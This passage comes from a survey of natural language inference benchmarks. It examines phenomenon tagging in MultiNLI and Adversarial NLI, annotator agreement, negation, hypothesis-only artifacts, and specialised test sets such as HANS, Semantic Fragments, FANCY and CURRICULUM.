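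AL Jallad and colleagues propose that linguists build a global hierarchy of phenomena, similar to an ISO standard. Agreement on names and definitions would help, but a single hierarchy seems less realistic. Apposition appears in three branches of one existing list, and the best grouping depends on whether the user wants to diagnose a parser, a dictionary or a whole language model. A standard could instead define fine-grained tags, each with a few borderline examples and a test for whether an item needs the tag, and let researchers group them. Converting old results would still take work. A script could move GLUE's "downward monotone" items into CLUE's monotonicity category, but someone would have to read the FraCaS quantifier problems one by one to divide them among GLUE's tags.

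## What do the large datasets contain?

Most pairs in SNLI, MultiNLI and Adversarial NLI came without phenomenon tags, so somebody has to read them to find out what they test. Two teams have done this for thousands of pairs. Joshi, Aditya and colleagues (2020) tagged part of MultiNLI in *TaxiNLI*. Williams and colleagues tagged the development sets of Adversarial NLI, which researchers use to check models before the final test.

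| | TaxiNLI | Adversarial NLI study |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 10,071 | 3,200 |
| Annotators | Two trained non-experts | One linguist, with a second who re-tagged 300 pairs |
| Tags in the scheme | 15 | 40 |
| Average tags per pair | 1.6 | 2.3 for the first linguist, 3.0 for the second |

Both teams tagged a phenomenon only if a reader needs it to reach the label.

### MultiNLI

Joshi and colleagues sampled their pairs evenly across labels and genres. Their 15 categories fall into three branches, one of which has two parts.

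| Branch | Categories | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Linguistic | Lexical, syntactic, factivity | From "Anakin was an excellent pilot" to "The piloting skills of Anakin were excellent" (syntactic) |
| Logical: connectives | Negation, "and" and "or", quantifiers, conditionals, comparatives | From some travellers adding two islands to their trip to "No one" going there (quantifiers) |
| Logical: deductions | Relational, spatial, temporal, causal, coreference | From "my sister wrote a story" to "My sibling created a story" (relational) |
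| Knowledge | World, taxonomic | From stepping on a pansy to crushing a flower (taxonomic) |

The annotators were not linguists, so they answered a questionnaire in everyday language. It asked, for example, whether they had needed facts from a history book, or whether the second sentence paraphrased the first.

Lexical and syntactic items are the most common in the results. Most syntactic items are entailments, and a large share of the negation items are contradictions. Relational and spatial items are rare, and only 19 of the 10,071 pairs have the taxonomic tag (nine entailments, seven contradictions and three neutral pairs).

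Nineteen is very few for the step from a specific term to a general one, the textbook example of inference from word meaning. The category definitions probably explain part of the low count. A sister is a kind of sibling, just as a pansy is a kind of flower, but the sister example counts as relational. Annotators may also have labeled some of these replacements as lexical. MultiNLI therefore probably contains more steps of this kind than the count suggests, but finding out how many more would require rereading the pairs.

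Neutral pairs were hard to categorize because the hypothesis often had little to do with the premise, so the annotators categorized them only if the two sentences shared a subject or object. They tagged many of these pairs "causal" because the hypothesis adds a motive. In one, the premise describes how Nelson Rockefeller flattered Franklin Roosevelt, and the hypothesis is that he did so "in order to gain political favor". To label this pair neutral, a reader only has to notice that the premise doesn't give this motive. A model could therefore do well on such pairs without being able to work out what causes what.

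### Why rare categories should stay on the list

Joshi and colleagues kept only categories that were "sufficiently represented in NLI datasets". They dropped counting and arithmetic after finding hardly any examples in a pilot study, and left out implicature and presupposition because other researchers had found them rare.

Excluding rare categories from the list makes annotation easier, but one of the study's questions was which categories NLI datasets rarely capture, and that can't be answered from a list without them. The results have no row for arithmetic, so a reader cannot tell whether MultiNLI has none, has a little, or has some that the annotators put under another heading.

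A pilot study is also too small to show that a kind of inference is missing. Joshi and colleagues' first annotator went through roughly 300 MultiNLI pairs. If 0.3% of all pairs needed arithmetic, the chance of finding none in a sample of 300 would be 0.997³⁰⁰, or about 40%. But MultiNLI as a whole would contain about 1,300 such pairs, and the 10,071 tagged pairs would contain about 30, more than have the taxonomic tag. Keeping the arithmetic category would have added one question per pair and produced a usable estimate, even if that estimate was zero.

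MultiNLI still contains some presupposition. One example of factivity infers "There is an Azalea Festival at the Nezu Shrine" from a sentence about "the Azalea Festival" at a Tokyo shrine, which is the kind of presupposition that "the" triggers. But the factivity count combines these with other inferences about what exists or happened, so it doesn't measure how well MultiNLI covers presupposition.

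### Adversarial NLI

For Adversarial NLI, crowdworkers tried to write hypotheses that a particular model would mislabel. Three researchers independently read pairs from the first round, then merged their notes into a list of tags with up to four levels. Five of the main tags come from a smaller analysis by Nie and colleagues, and a sixth covers spelling mistakes, ambiguity and wrong labels. The table shows the percentage of pairs with each main tag. The columns add up to more than 100% because most pairs have several tags.

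| Main tag | What it includes | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical | Dates, ages, counting, numbers used as names | 40.8 | 38.5 | 20.3 |
| Basic | Word meaning, negation, comparatives, "and" and "or", idioms | 31.4 | 41.2 | 50.2 |
| Reference | Coreference, names, family relations | 24.5 | 29.4 | 27.5 |
| Tricky | Rearranged sentences, implicature, presupposition, wordplay, foreign words | 29.5 | 29.1 | 25.6 |
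| Reasoning | Facts, plausibility, parts and places | 58.4 | 62.7 | 63.9 |

This mixture is very different from MultiNLI's. TaxiNLI dropped counting and arithmetic as categories because numbers were too rare, but numbers matter in two-fifths of the examples in the first round.

One new tag, "exhaustification", covers hypotheses that are false only if the premise mentions everything relevant. For example, a premise says that linguistics involves the analysis of form, meaning and language in context, and the hypothesis says that it is concerned only with form and meaning. Other examples depend more heavily on what the premise leaves out. One premise says that William Faulkner wrote *The Sound and the Fury*, and the hypothesis attributes the novel to the rapper Two Chainz. The official label is contradiction, which rests on the assumption that the premise would have mentioned any second author.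 LoBue and Yates called a similar assumption omniscience.

### Why the mixture changed between rounds

The crowdworkers had to find the model's mistakes, so what they wrote depended on what it got wrong. The first-round model was a BERT model trained on SNLI and MultiNLI, and it often made mistakes with numbers. The developers then added the first-round pairs to the next model's training data. If that model handles dates better, workers will find fewer mistakes with dates and will move on to something else. Williams and colleagues give this as a reason for the decline in numerical items, and the later models did do better on numerical items from earlier rounds.

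However, the percentages suggest that the source of the text mattered more. Rounds 1 and 2 both used Wikipedia, and the numerical share fell by only 2.3 points between them. It fell by 18.2 points in round 3, when the developers added news, fiction, how-to guides and other texts with fewer numbers. The opponent also changed in that round, so the two effects cannot be separated using the totals alone. Comparing only the Wikipedia pairs from each round would separate them better.

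In either case, the shares do not measure how often people need each kind of inference, or even how often understanding Wikipedia requires it. A phenomenon can be rare in Adversarial NLI because the model that workers were trying to fool already handled it, because the source texts did not contain it, or because the workers never thought of it.

### Which types were hardest?

Williams and colleagues tested eight models from around 2020, including the ones that annotators had tried to fool when writing the dataset. For each tag, they measured the average probability each model gave the correct label. This is more sensitive than accuracy because it distinguishes a model that gives the correct label a probability of 0.45 from one that gives it 0.05, even if both choose the wrong label. The best model overall, ALBERT-XXLarge, averaged 0.64 on numerical items, 0.63 on basic ones, 0.61 on both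 reference and reasoning, and 0.56 on tricky ones.

Among the common finer tags, the models did poorly on facts, coreference, negation and rearranged sentences. A lack of examples does not convincingly explain this, since each of these tags appears in about a tenth of the pairs or more. The models also had trouble with rarer types, including counting, ages, idioms, implicature and exhaustification, for which they may have had too few examples. ALBERT got 63% of all the development pairs right, and even the largest models that Madaan and colleagues tested in 2024 did not exceed 70% on the dataset.

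The workers chose the negation items because those items had fooled an earlier model, so they are probably harder than typical sentences with negation. The scores therefore don't cleanly rank the phenomena by difficulty.

### Differences between genres

The tags for Adversarial NLI show how much the source of the premise affects what a dataset tests. This table gives the percentage of pairs in each genre that have each main tag.

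| Genre | Numerical | Basic | Reference | Tricky | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 39.7 | 36.8 | 27.5 | 29.0 | 61.7 |
| Fiction | 3.5 | 41.0 | 21.0 | 28.5 | 67.5 |
| News | 17.2 | 54.5 | 19.7 | 25.3 | 59.6 |
| How-to guides | 10.5 | 48.5 | 14.5 | 24.0 | 62.5 |

Numerical items vary most, because the opening lines of Wikipedia articles often give dates, while short stories often don't. "Tricky" items vary little, perhaps because a worker can rearrange a sentence or make a pun whatever the premise is about.

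A model can also do better on the same phenomenon in one genre than in another. ALBERT gave the correct label an average probability of 0.71 for reference items in how-to guides but only 0.50 in fiction. Working out who "she" is in a story with three women is harder than working out what "it" is in instructions for mending a tap. A single score for coreference would therefore depend on the mix of genres.

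MultiNLI's genres differ too. Joshi and colleagues found that nearly a quarter of the pairs combining "and" or "or" with a quantifier came from telephone conversations, which were only one of the ten genres. In one conversation, a speaker says that a lot of people are on death row but "not very many" actually get killed.

SNLI has no comparable variety. *MorphNLI* (2025), which presents a method that turns the premise into the hypothesis step by step, leaves SNLI out of its main tests, partly because SNLI does not cover the way logical words combine.

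### How far can we trust the tags?

In TaxiNLI, the two annotators both tagged 600 of the pairs. Their agreement beyond chance, measured by Fleiss's kappa, averaged 0.226 across the categories. This is low, although Joshi and colleagues call it reasonable. Agreement was especially low for the syntactic, relational and world knowledge categories. The low agreement on "syntactic" weakens one of the main findings, because it is one of the two categories that dominate the dataset.

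The annotators' comments help explain the disagreement. When the hypothesis replaced one name with another, they were unsure whether to choose "lexical" or "coreference". When it changed 5,000 to 2,000, some considered "quantifier", which the designers had meant for words such as "all" and "some". Idioms did not fit any category, and the "uh"s in the telephone conversations made some premises hard to follow.

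The Adversarial NLI figures look much better. The two linguists agreed on average 72% of the time for main tags and 91% for fine ones. Williams and colleagues compare these percentages with a chance level of 50%, but chance agreement on a rare tag is far higher because both annotators leave it off most pairs. For example, each linguist used the family tag on five of the 300 pairs. If they had each picked their five pairs at random, they would still have agreed on about 97% of the pairs.

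Kappa corrects for this. If P is the observed agreement and C the agreement expected by chance, then:

κ = (P − C) / (1 − C)

Applying this to the published counts gives about 0.75 for numerical items and 0.7 for negation, which is good, but no more than about 0.1 for the main "reasoning" tag. One linguist used that tag on 176 pairs and the other on 226, and they agreed only 59.1% of the time. The finding that about 60% of Adversarial NLI requires reasoning therefore depends heavily on who did the tagging, while the counts of numbers and negation are more reliable.

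On another measure, the two studies are quite similar. Between them, the linguists used an average of 4.07 different tags per pair and had 1.20 of these in common, or 29%. The average for TaxiNLI was 24%. The linguists had many more tags to choose from, so their expertise may still have made a difference, but hiring experts clearly did not solve the problem.

### Negations that can be ignored

Tagging one phenomenon in several datasets is easier. In *An Analysis of Natural Language Inference Benchmarks through the Lens of Negation*, Hossain, Kovatchev and colleagues (2020) used a program to find sentences with a negation. Negations appeared in 27% to 30% of sentences from conversations, 28% of those from books and 9% of those from Wikipedia. They then took 100 pairs with negation from each of three NLI datasets and checked by hand whether removing the negation would change the label. If it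 would not, a reader can ignore the negation and still label the pair correctly.

| Dataset | Sentences with negation | Negations a reader can ignore | In entailments | In contradictions | In neutral pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 7.2% | 76% | 77% | 75% (with neutral pairs) | 75% (with contradictions) |
| SNLI | 1.2% | 48% | 38% | 24% | 93% |
| MultiNLI | 22.6% | 52% | 78% | 24% | 83% |

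SNLI has few negations because captions describe what is in a photo, not what is missing from it. At most 2.4% of its pairs contain one, and the negation affects the label in only about half of those, or roughly 60 to 120 pairs in a test set of 10,000.

Counting negations overstates how well MultiNLI covers them. The dataset has about as many negations as ordinary English, but a reader can ignore half of them and still label the pair correctly. Those that matter are concentrated in contradictions, and far fewer are in pairs where the hypothesis follows from the premise.

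Such items can hide a model's weakness. In *An Analysis of Negation in Natural Language Understanding Corpora*, Hossain, Chinnappa and Blanco (2022) later repeated the exercise on eight other datasets, including QNLI, a GLUE task that asks whether a passage contains the answer to a question. The model RoBERTa scored 0.93 on QNLI items without negation and 0.91 on those with it, where 1 is perfect. But 97.7% of those negations could be ignored, so the 0.91 is almost no evidence of whether the model understood negation. On the remaining items RoBERTa scored only 0.67, though that score is imprecise because there were only about 20 of them.

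Negations that don't affect the label still have some use in a test. One SNLI premise describes "a man with no shirt on" performing with a baton, and the hypothesis is that a man is doing things with a baton. The label would be entailment whether or not the man was wearing a shirt. A model that treats every "no" as a sign of contradiction will get this item wrong, so the item can reveal that error, though a correct answer doesn't show that a model understands "no".

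### Hypotheses that give away the label

A model that isn't given the premise should do no better than guessing. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) tested this with a simple text classifier trained on the hypotheses alone. The classifier chose the correct label for 67.0% of the SNLI test pairs, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI's two test sets, it got 53.9% and 52.3%, compared with about 35%.

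Some of those correct answers were lucky guesses. If the classifier found a reliable clue in some pairs and guessed on the rest, the pairs with clues would make up about half of SNLI and 30% of MultiNLI.

These annotation artifacts come from the shortcuts that crowdworkers used to write hypotheses quickly. One SNLI premise is about a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock. Its three hypotheses show the usual methods:

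- For the entailment, the worker made the description vaguer: "There are at least three people on a loading dock."
- For the neutral hypothesis, the worker added a purpose, which was to help provide for her family.
- The contradiction has a "not" in it: "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks."

To find the words that give away a label, Gururangan and colleagues used pointwise mutual information:

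PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / (p(word) × p(label)) ]

This measure is zero if the word is equally common with every label, and positive if the word occurs with one label more often than chance would predict. In a part of SNLI that other researchers analysed later, 84% of the hypotheses containing "sleeping" were contradictions, about two and a half times the third expected by chance. This makes sense because sleeping rules out almost anything else that people do in photos. "Cat" is also a sign of contradiction, probably because so many of the photos show dogs.

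The instructions themselves seem to have suggested some of these shortcuts. Their example of an entailment was "There are animals outdoors", and both "animal" and "outdoors" became strong signs of entailment. Length is a clue as well. In SNLI, half of the hypotheses with five words or fewer are entailments, and half of those with at least twelve are neutral. (These counts include punctuation marks.)

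Gururangan and colleagues then retested three leading models of the time on the pairs that their classifier had got wrong. The best model's accuracy fell from 86.5% on all of SNLI to 72.7% on these pairs, and from 77.0% to 64.1% on the MultiNLI test set drawn from familiar genres. The models had plainly benefited from the clues, although some of the drop may have another cause, because pairs with unusual or doubtful hypotheses are likely to be hard for any model.

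Deleting the easy pairs does not solve the problem, because it creates new clues. If a designer removes every contradiction with the word "no", the remaining hypotheses with "no" will be entailments or neutral. Deleting easy pairs also removes good items, such as those where "animal" follows from "dog". Gururangan and colleagues point out that an artifact does not make any single pair wrong. The problem is that certain words are unevenly distributed across the labels, so they suggest balancing them.

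### Are artifacts still a problem?

The datasets have not changed, so they still contain the clues. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) reports that a small model scores 61.6% on SNLI when given only the hypothesis and 89.4% when given both sentences. It proposes judging systems against a baseline of 61.6%, not 33.3%.

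Adversarial collection reduced the problem but did not remove it. Nie and colleagues found that a RoBERTa model trained only on the hypotheses of Adversarial NLI got 51.0% right in round 1 and about 42% in rounds 2 and 3. Including the premises raised accuracy to 71.3% in round 1, but by less than two points in the later rounds. Nie and colleagues attribute the small gains to the difficulty of the later test pairs, since the same training data produced a good score on MultiNLI.

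Replacing crowdworkers with language models can make labels easier to guess from the hypothesis alone. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, Proebsting and Poliak (2024) gave GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral the original SNLI instructions. Classifiers given only the hypotheses reached 86% to 96% accuracy on the models' hypotheses, compared with 72% on the human-written ones. The phrase "swimming in a pool" appeared in more than 10,000 of GPT-4's roughly 45,000 contradictions. Checking labels one at a time doesn't reveal this repetition. Proebsting and Poliak agreed with 94% of the labels in 300 of GPT-4's pairs, slightly more than for SNLI.

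Schlegel, Nenadic and Batista-Navarro (2020), in *Beyond Leaderboards*, a survey of weaknesses in NLI data, warn that clues may remain in a dataset even when a hypothesis-only model does no better than chance. Some clues appear only when the premise and hypothesis are compared. The survey cites a count of pairs in which every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise. Of these, 2,158 were entailments and 261 were not, so a program that answers "entailment" for every such pair would be right 89% of the time.

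### Tagged, needed and still not tested

Even a negation that determines the label may not test whether a model understands negation. The table compares three SNLI pairs.

| Premise | Hypothesis | Label | Does the label depend on the negation? | Answer if "no" or "not" always means contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A man with no shirt on is performing with a baton | A man is doing things with a baton | Entailment | No | Wrong |
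| A woman is selling bamboo sticks | She is not taking money for any of them | Contradiction | Yes | Right |
| A fighter jet has landed outside | It is not moving | Entailment | Yes | Wrong |

All three would count as examples of negation in an automatic search. Under the stricter standard of the two hand-tagging studies, the second and third would have the tag. But only the third requires a model to combine "not" with the rest of the sentence and also defeats the shortcut. (The label assumes that a jet that has landed isn't still rolling along the runway.)

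Category scores can mislead for the same reason. In TaxiNLI, BERT was more likely to answer correctly when an item involved negation or a syntactic change. Joshi and colleagues observed that accuracy tended to be high in categories where one label was especially common. BERT may have learned how those phenomena affect meaning, or only which label usually goes with them. Only tagged items whose labels differ from what the usual clues predict can distinguish these explanations.

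### Automatic audits

Programs can now search for such clues without a researcher guessing them first. *UNMASK* (2026) describes a system that identified ten suspicious features in MultiNLI and then tested whether models rely on them. The three most influential features measured how many words the two sentences share. They applied to between 26% and 89% of the training pairs and changed the models' predictions by 11 to 15 percentage points in the tests. The system also found that negation in the hypothesis was a clue to contradiction and that the length of the hypothesis was a clue to neutral, as Gururangan and colleagues had found eight years earlier.

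This kind of audit finds features that predict a label too well, but not phenomena that are missing, because a dataset with no arithmetic has no arithmetic clues. Simple measures of language cannot replace tags either. *Four Quadrants of Difficulty* (2026) compared measures such as length and readability with the difficulty of SNLI items, and found that they poorly predicted which items were hard for models to learn.

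Language models might be able to do the tagging. *LiTEx* (2025) provides reasoning categories for explanations of NLI labels, and prompts for applying them with a model. Classifying an explanation should be easier than tagging a pair, because an explanation such as "a dog is an animal" already states the reason for the label. TaxiNLI's annotators had to work out the reason first.

In one prompt, *LiTEx* gives the model a pair with its label and asks for every category that "could reasonably support the label". This is a looser standard than asking which categories a reader needs to infer the label, and would probably produce more tags per pair. To measure coverage this way, a designer could also have the model rewrite each pair without the tagged phenomenon, then ask people whether the label had changed. That is an ordinary NLI question, so people could answer it without knowing what "factivity"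 means.

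## Do specialised test sets fill the gaps?

The large datasets contain few examples of many phenomena, and a model can label some of those examples correctly with a shortcut. Researchers can instead build a narrow test for each phenomenon and combine the tests to cover the whole inventory. Each designer then has to control only one phenomenon, and a low score is easier to interpret. The material comes from annotations made for other purposes, from sentence templates, or from experts who write every pair by hand.

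### Turning old annotations into NLI pairs

For *Inference is Everything*, White, Rastogi and colleagues (2017) wanted tests as focused as FraCaS and as large as SNLI. Experts could not write hundreds of thousands of problems, so the researchers took data in which people had already marked some aspect of meaning and converted it into inference problems, a method known as recasting.

One source was a set of puzzles about pronouns. In "The bee landed on the flower because it wanted pollen", an annotation records that "it" is the bee. The conversion has four steps:

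1. Use the sentence as the premise.
2. Replace "it" with "the bee" to make a hypothesis, and label the pair "entailed".
3. Replace "it" with "the flower" to make another hypothesis, and label that pair "not entailed".
4. Do the same with a twin sentence that ends "it had pollen". The labels swap, because "it" is now the flower.

A reader can reject "the flower wanted pollen" without seeing the premise, but only by using the knowledge of bees and flowers that the puzzle was meant to test.

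In another source, people had read sentences such as "The antibody killed the virus" and rated from 1 to 5 how likely it was that the antibody caused the killing. White and colleagues turned this question into the hypothesis "The antibody caused the killing to happen", and counted a rating of 4 or 5 as entailed and anything lower as not entailed. The method produced some strange English, such as "He changes location during the turning" for a sentence about a man who turned himself in to the authorities.

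The third source was a set of paraphrase judgements, such as whether "our work must continue" means the same as "our labor must continue". The three sources produced about 313,000 pairs, but only 3,661 were about pronouns. One annotator checked 100 pairs from each source and accepted 98% of the labels for pronouns, 94% for the ratings and 85% for paraphrases, compared with 91% for SNLI. Recast labels can therefore be as accurate as crowdsourced ones, depending on the original data.

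White and colleagues also used the new data to investigate SNLI. A model trained on SNLI got 48.8% of the pronoun pairs right, where guessing would give 50%. They took this as a sign that SNLI contains few pronoun problems, but it is weak evidence, because a model trained on the pronoun pairs themselves did no better (49.5%). Stronger evidence comes from their reading of 100 random SNLI examples. They found none whose label depended on working out what a pronoun referred to, so such examples probably make up less than about 3% of the dataset.

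### The Diverse NLI Collection

*Collecting Diverse Natural Language Inference Problems for Sentence Representation Evaluation* (Poliak, Haldar and colleagues, 2018) recasts 13 datasets into 570,459 pairs, called the Diverse NLI Collection. The collection has two labels and covers seven phenomena.

| Phenomenon | Pairs | What the reader must decide |
|---|---|---|
| Named entities | 321,376 | Whether a name belongs to a person, a place or something else |
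| Verbs in particular constructions | 152,221 | What follows from, for example, "didn't remember to eat" as opposed to "didn't remember that she ate" |
| Event factuality | 47,720 | Whether an event happened |
| Relations | 25,132 | Whether a sentence shows, for example, where somebody was born |
| Puns | 17,546 | Whether a sentence contains a pun |
| Sentiment | 6,000 | Whether a reviewer liked something |
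| Gendered pronouns | 464 | Whom "he" or "she" refers to |

The size of each part of the collection depends on which annotations already existed. More than half of the collection is about named entities, and this part is a poor test of inference. A model given only the hypotheses got 91.5% of these pairs right, almost as many as one given both sentences (92.5%). "Hong Kong", for example, appears 130 times in the training data and is always a location, so a model can memorise it.

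A model trained on MultiNLI got 70% right on MultiNLI but only 45% to 67% on the recast data. Poliak and colleagues suggest that MultiNLI does not test these abilities, although its creators aimed to cover nearly the full complexity of the language. This is convincing for event factuality, where the model scored 55%, but less convincing for puns. Inferring "Kim heard a pun" from "Kim heard masks have no face value" requires identifying what kind of sentence Kim heard, and there is little reason for an ordinary NLI dataset to include that task.

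### HANS

*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) used templates to test for three shortcuts that a model might learn from ordinary NLI data. Each shortcut in the table is a special case of the one above it.

| Shortcut: accept the hypothesis if... | Premise | Hypothesis that the shortcut wrongly accepts |
|---|---|---|
| all its words are in the premise | The doctor was paid by the actor | The doctor paid the actor |
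| it is an unbroken stretch of the premise | The doctor near the actor danced | The actor danced |
| it is a complete grammatical unit of the premise | If the artist slept, the actor ran | The artist slept |

MultiNLI does little to discourage these shortcuts. Only the 261 pairs mentioned earlier contradict the first shortcut. McCoy and colleagues found that in 133 of them, the premise has a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in the premise "I don't care" and the hypothesis "I care". A model can handle those 133 pairs by learning a second shortcut about negation.

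Their test set, HANS, has 30,000 pairs made from 30 templates. The shortcut gives the right answer in half of the pairs, so a model cannot succeed by always rejecting the hypothesis. McCoy and colleagues also chose words that make both versions of an event plausible. A doctor is about as likely to pay an actor as an actor is to pay a doctor, so world knowledge doesn't reveal the answer, unlike in the example of the bee and the flower.

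HANS has two labels because the line between neutral and contradiction was often unclear. "The actor was helped by the judge" leaves open whether the actor also helped the judge, but it suggests that he didn't.

On HANS, BERT and three older models nearly always answered "entailment", and they mostly scored below 10% on the pairs where this was wrong. BERT did somewhat better on a few templates. It got 39% right when the premise joined two people with "and" ("The actor and the doctor saw the artist" does not entail "The actor saw the doctor"), but 0% when the hypothesis swapped the subject and object. Other research had found that BERT could tell subjects from objects, so McCoy and colleagues blamed much of the failure on the training data. Adding examples like those in HANS to that data reduced the problem.

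HANS is a good test of whether a model has learned these shortcuts, but its scores are hard to match to an inventory of phenomena. The items for the first shortcut include passives, conjunctions and swapped subjects, so a low average doesn't show which of these the model gets wrong.

### Learning a phenomenon in minutes

*Probing Natural Language Inference Models through Semantic Fragments* (Richardson, Hu and colleagues, 2019) describes templates for eight sets, or "fragments", organised by phenomenon: negation, "and", quantifiers, counting, conditionals, comparatives, and an easy and a hard version of monotonicity. In one item, "Dan didn't visit Rwanda" follows from the statement that Dan and three others "have only visited Georgia". In the six logic fragments, the names in the test items never appear in the training items.

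A program generates the monotonicity examples by replacing words, much as HELP's did. From "All black mammals saw exactly 5 stallions who danced", it derives "A brown or black poodle saw exactly 5 stallions who danced". This follows only if black poodles exist, an assumption built into the program's rule that "all" is stronger than "a".

BERT, trained on SNLI and MultiNLI, averaged 47% on the six logic fragments and 63% on the two monotonicity fragments. Richardson and colleagues then trained it further on up to 3,000 examples from a fragment, which often took only a few minutes. Its average rose to 98% on both groups, while its accuracy on MultiNLI fell by just 1.3 points. Two weaker models also improved but lost about six or seven points on MultiNLI.

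This result shows that BERT could learn the patterns but had lacked suitable examples, not that it had learned to reason about quantifiers or conditionals in general. Models that Richardson and colleagues trained only on the fragments also mastered most of them, yet scored below chance on ordinary benchmarks. The hypotheses in the fragments also contain clues to the correct label. A simple model given only the hypotheses got 49% right on logic and 57% on monotonicity, where always choosing the most common label gives about 34%. One likely cause is that the program often made contradictions by inserting "no" or negating the verb.

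Some evidence suggests that the learning went beyond memorised words. BERT still did well on monotonicity when the researchers replaced all the nouns and verbs with ones it had not seen in training. But the sentence patterns stayed the same, and Richardson and colleagues leave open how far such learning extends beyond a narrow fragment of language.

### A test written by hand

*FANCY* is smaller but more varied. Rocchietti, Achena and colleagues (2022), in *FANCY*, wrote about 1,000 pairs for each of four phenomena, using simple sentences so that nothing else would cause mistakes. They labelled the pairs in both directions and gave them finer tags. RoBERTa, which scored 90% on MultiNLI, did worse on all four:

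| Phenomenon | RoBERTa's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Negation | 82% |
| Factivity | 75% |
| Common sense | 68% |
| More general and more specific terms | 60% |

The finer tags show how misleading the last figure is. RoBERTa got 82% of the upward monotone items right but only 15% of the downward ones. Negation varied as well. It mislabelled 5 of 75 items with a negative prefix, as in "illegal", but 16 of 32 in which the negation applied to only part of the sentence. ("Mary does not read carefully" doesn't deny that Mary reads.)

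Hand-written items can still have doubtful labels. *FANCY* labels "The man was born in 1950" as entailing "The man was 18 in 1968", although he would have been 17 until his birthday that year.

### CURRICULUM

Chen and Gao (2022) combined 36 existing datasets into one benchmark, *CURRICULUM*, with one dataset or group of sources for each phenomenon. They looked for public English datasets that test specific phenomena, and left out any that need specialist knowledge, such as medicine. They started from sources including GLUE's diagnostic set and the Diverse NLI Collection, and added more complex kinds of reasoning.

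| Category | Phenomena | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical | 5 | More general terms, named entities |
| Syntactic | 4 | Paraphrases, alternations |
| Semantic | 6 | Coreference, sentiment, puns |
| Logical | 7 | Negation, counting, monotonicity |
| Analytical | 2 | Analytical puzzles, chains of explanation |
| Common sense | 4 | Physical and social situations |
| Comprehension | 4 | Long passages, numbers in a text |
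| Special | 4 | Space, time, defeasible and counterfactual reasoning |

Sixteen of the 36 draw on the Diverse NLI Collection, Semantic Fragments or White and colleagues' data, so *CURRICULUM* inherits their strengths and faults. About half of the datasets were not originally built for NLI, and Chen and Gao had to convert many of these from tests of question answering or reading comprehension.

One conversion starts with a football report and the question of who caught the touchdown for the fewest yards. Combining the question with its answer, Mike Williams, gives an entailed hypothesis. Replacing Williams with Connor Barth, who is also named in the report, gives one that is not entailed. The original question requires comparing distances, but the converted item may not. The report mentions Barth for kicking a field goal, so a model can reject the second hypothesis because he did not catch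 anything.

Another conversion changes the inference relation from abduction to entailment. In one example, a story says that a man grabbed somebody's arm, and four answers give possible reasons. The conversion labels the best answer, that he wanted to get the other person's attention, as entailed. This is the problem with abductive items described earlier. The label also doesn't fit Chen and Gao's own definition of entailment, which requires the hypothesis to be "absolutely true" if the premise is.

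### How CURRICULUM measures difficulty

Chen and Gao measured how much the sentences help a model to predict the label. They trained one model on the pairs and another on only the labels, with an empty text as input. The score for a single item is:

log₂ (probability of the correct label, given the pair) − log₂ (probability of the correct label, given nothing)

Suppose the model given no input assigns the correct label a probability of 0.5. If the model given the sentences assigns it 0.9, the score is about 0.85. If that model assigns it 0.25, the score is −1, because the sentences made the prediction worse. A dataset's "V-information" is its average score, and a lower average means a harder dataset.

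Negation and conditionals ranked as easiest, at 1.13, and monotonicity as hardest, at −1.57. This ranking partly reflects how the datasets were built. The six taken entirely from Semantic Fragments all scored at least 0.75, and none of the other 30 scored above 0.55. Models can easily learn conditionals made from templates, but that does not mean conditionals in ordinary text are easy.

### What the 2022 models could do

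Chen and Gao first tested four models without further training. Two were trained only on MultiNLI, and their answers correlated negatively with the correct labels on most phenomena. A model that merely lacked a skill would score around zero, so the negative correlations probably also had a systematic cause, perhaps a difference in how the datasets use their labels. The other two, trained on SNLI, MultiNLI, Adversarial NLI and a fact-checking dataset, did better. Their correlations were positive on 28 of the 36 phenomena, but above 0.5 on only 10.

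They then gave one of the better models, a version of RoBERTa, between 10 and 1,000 training examples per label. It reached high accuracy on about 23 phenomena. But on 12 of these, a model that saw only the hypotheses also did well. That leaves 11 phenomena, less than a third of the benchmark, where high accuracy is good evidence that the model had learned to compare the two sentences.

Monotonicity was one of the phenomena on which performance did not improve, although BERT had mastered it in Richardson and colleagues' experiment. That experiment drew its training and test items from the same templates, whereas *CURRICULUM* took its training items from HELP and its test items from other sources, including MED. The models also differed, but the contrast suggests that learning one source's patterns is much easier than learning monotonicity.

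In a final test, Chen and Gao split each dataset into easy and hard items, trained RoBERTa on one part and tested it on the other. The skill transferred in both directions for only 8 of the 36 phenomena. On relational knowledge, for example, the model scored 83% when trained and tested on easy items and 98% when trained and tested on hard ones, but 38% when trained on easy items and tested on hard ones. With two labels, 38% is worse than random guessing, so what the model learned from the easy items seems to have led it to wrong answers on the hard ones.

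These models are now several generations old, but the experiments still show how much a good score can depend on the match between training and test data.

### What a sum of narrow tests misses

A model could pass separate tests of negation and counting and still fail when a sentence combines them. For example, "Nobody bought more than ten shares" entails "Nobody bought twenty shares", but the entailment fails if "somebody" replaces "nobody" in both sentences. Thirty-six phenomena form 630 pairs and 7,140 groups of three, too many to test each one thoroughly. A designer could instead sample the combinations that are common in real text.

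An average over 36 phenomena gives puns the same weight as negation, while an average over all the pairs in the Diverse NLI Collection gives named entities more weight than everything else combined. Neither average reflects how often a reader needs each skill. Reporting a separate score for each phenomenon avoids this problem, and anyone who needs a single figure could weight the scores by how often each phenomenon appears in tagged samples of ordinary text.

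**Labels.** The same label can mean different things in different parts of a collection.

| Source | When a hypothesis counts as entailed |
|---|---|
| White and colleagues' ratings | Annotators rated it as likely |
| Converted story questions in *CURRICULUM* | It is the best of the answers offered |
| Semantic Fragments | It follows by a logical rule |
| *FANCY* | It fits an ordinary reading, at least in some items |

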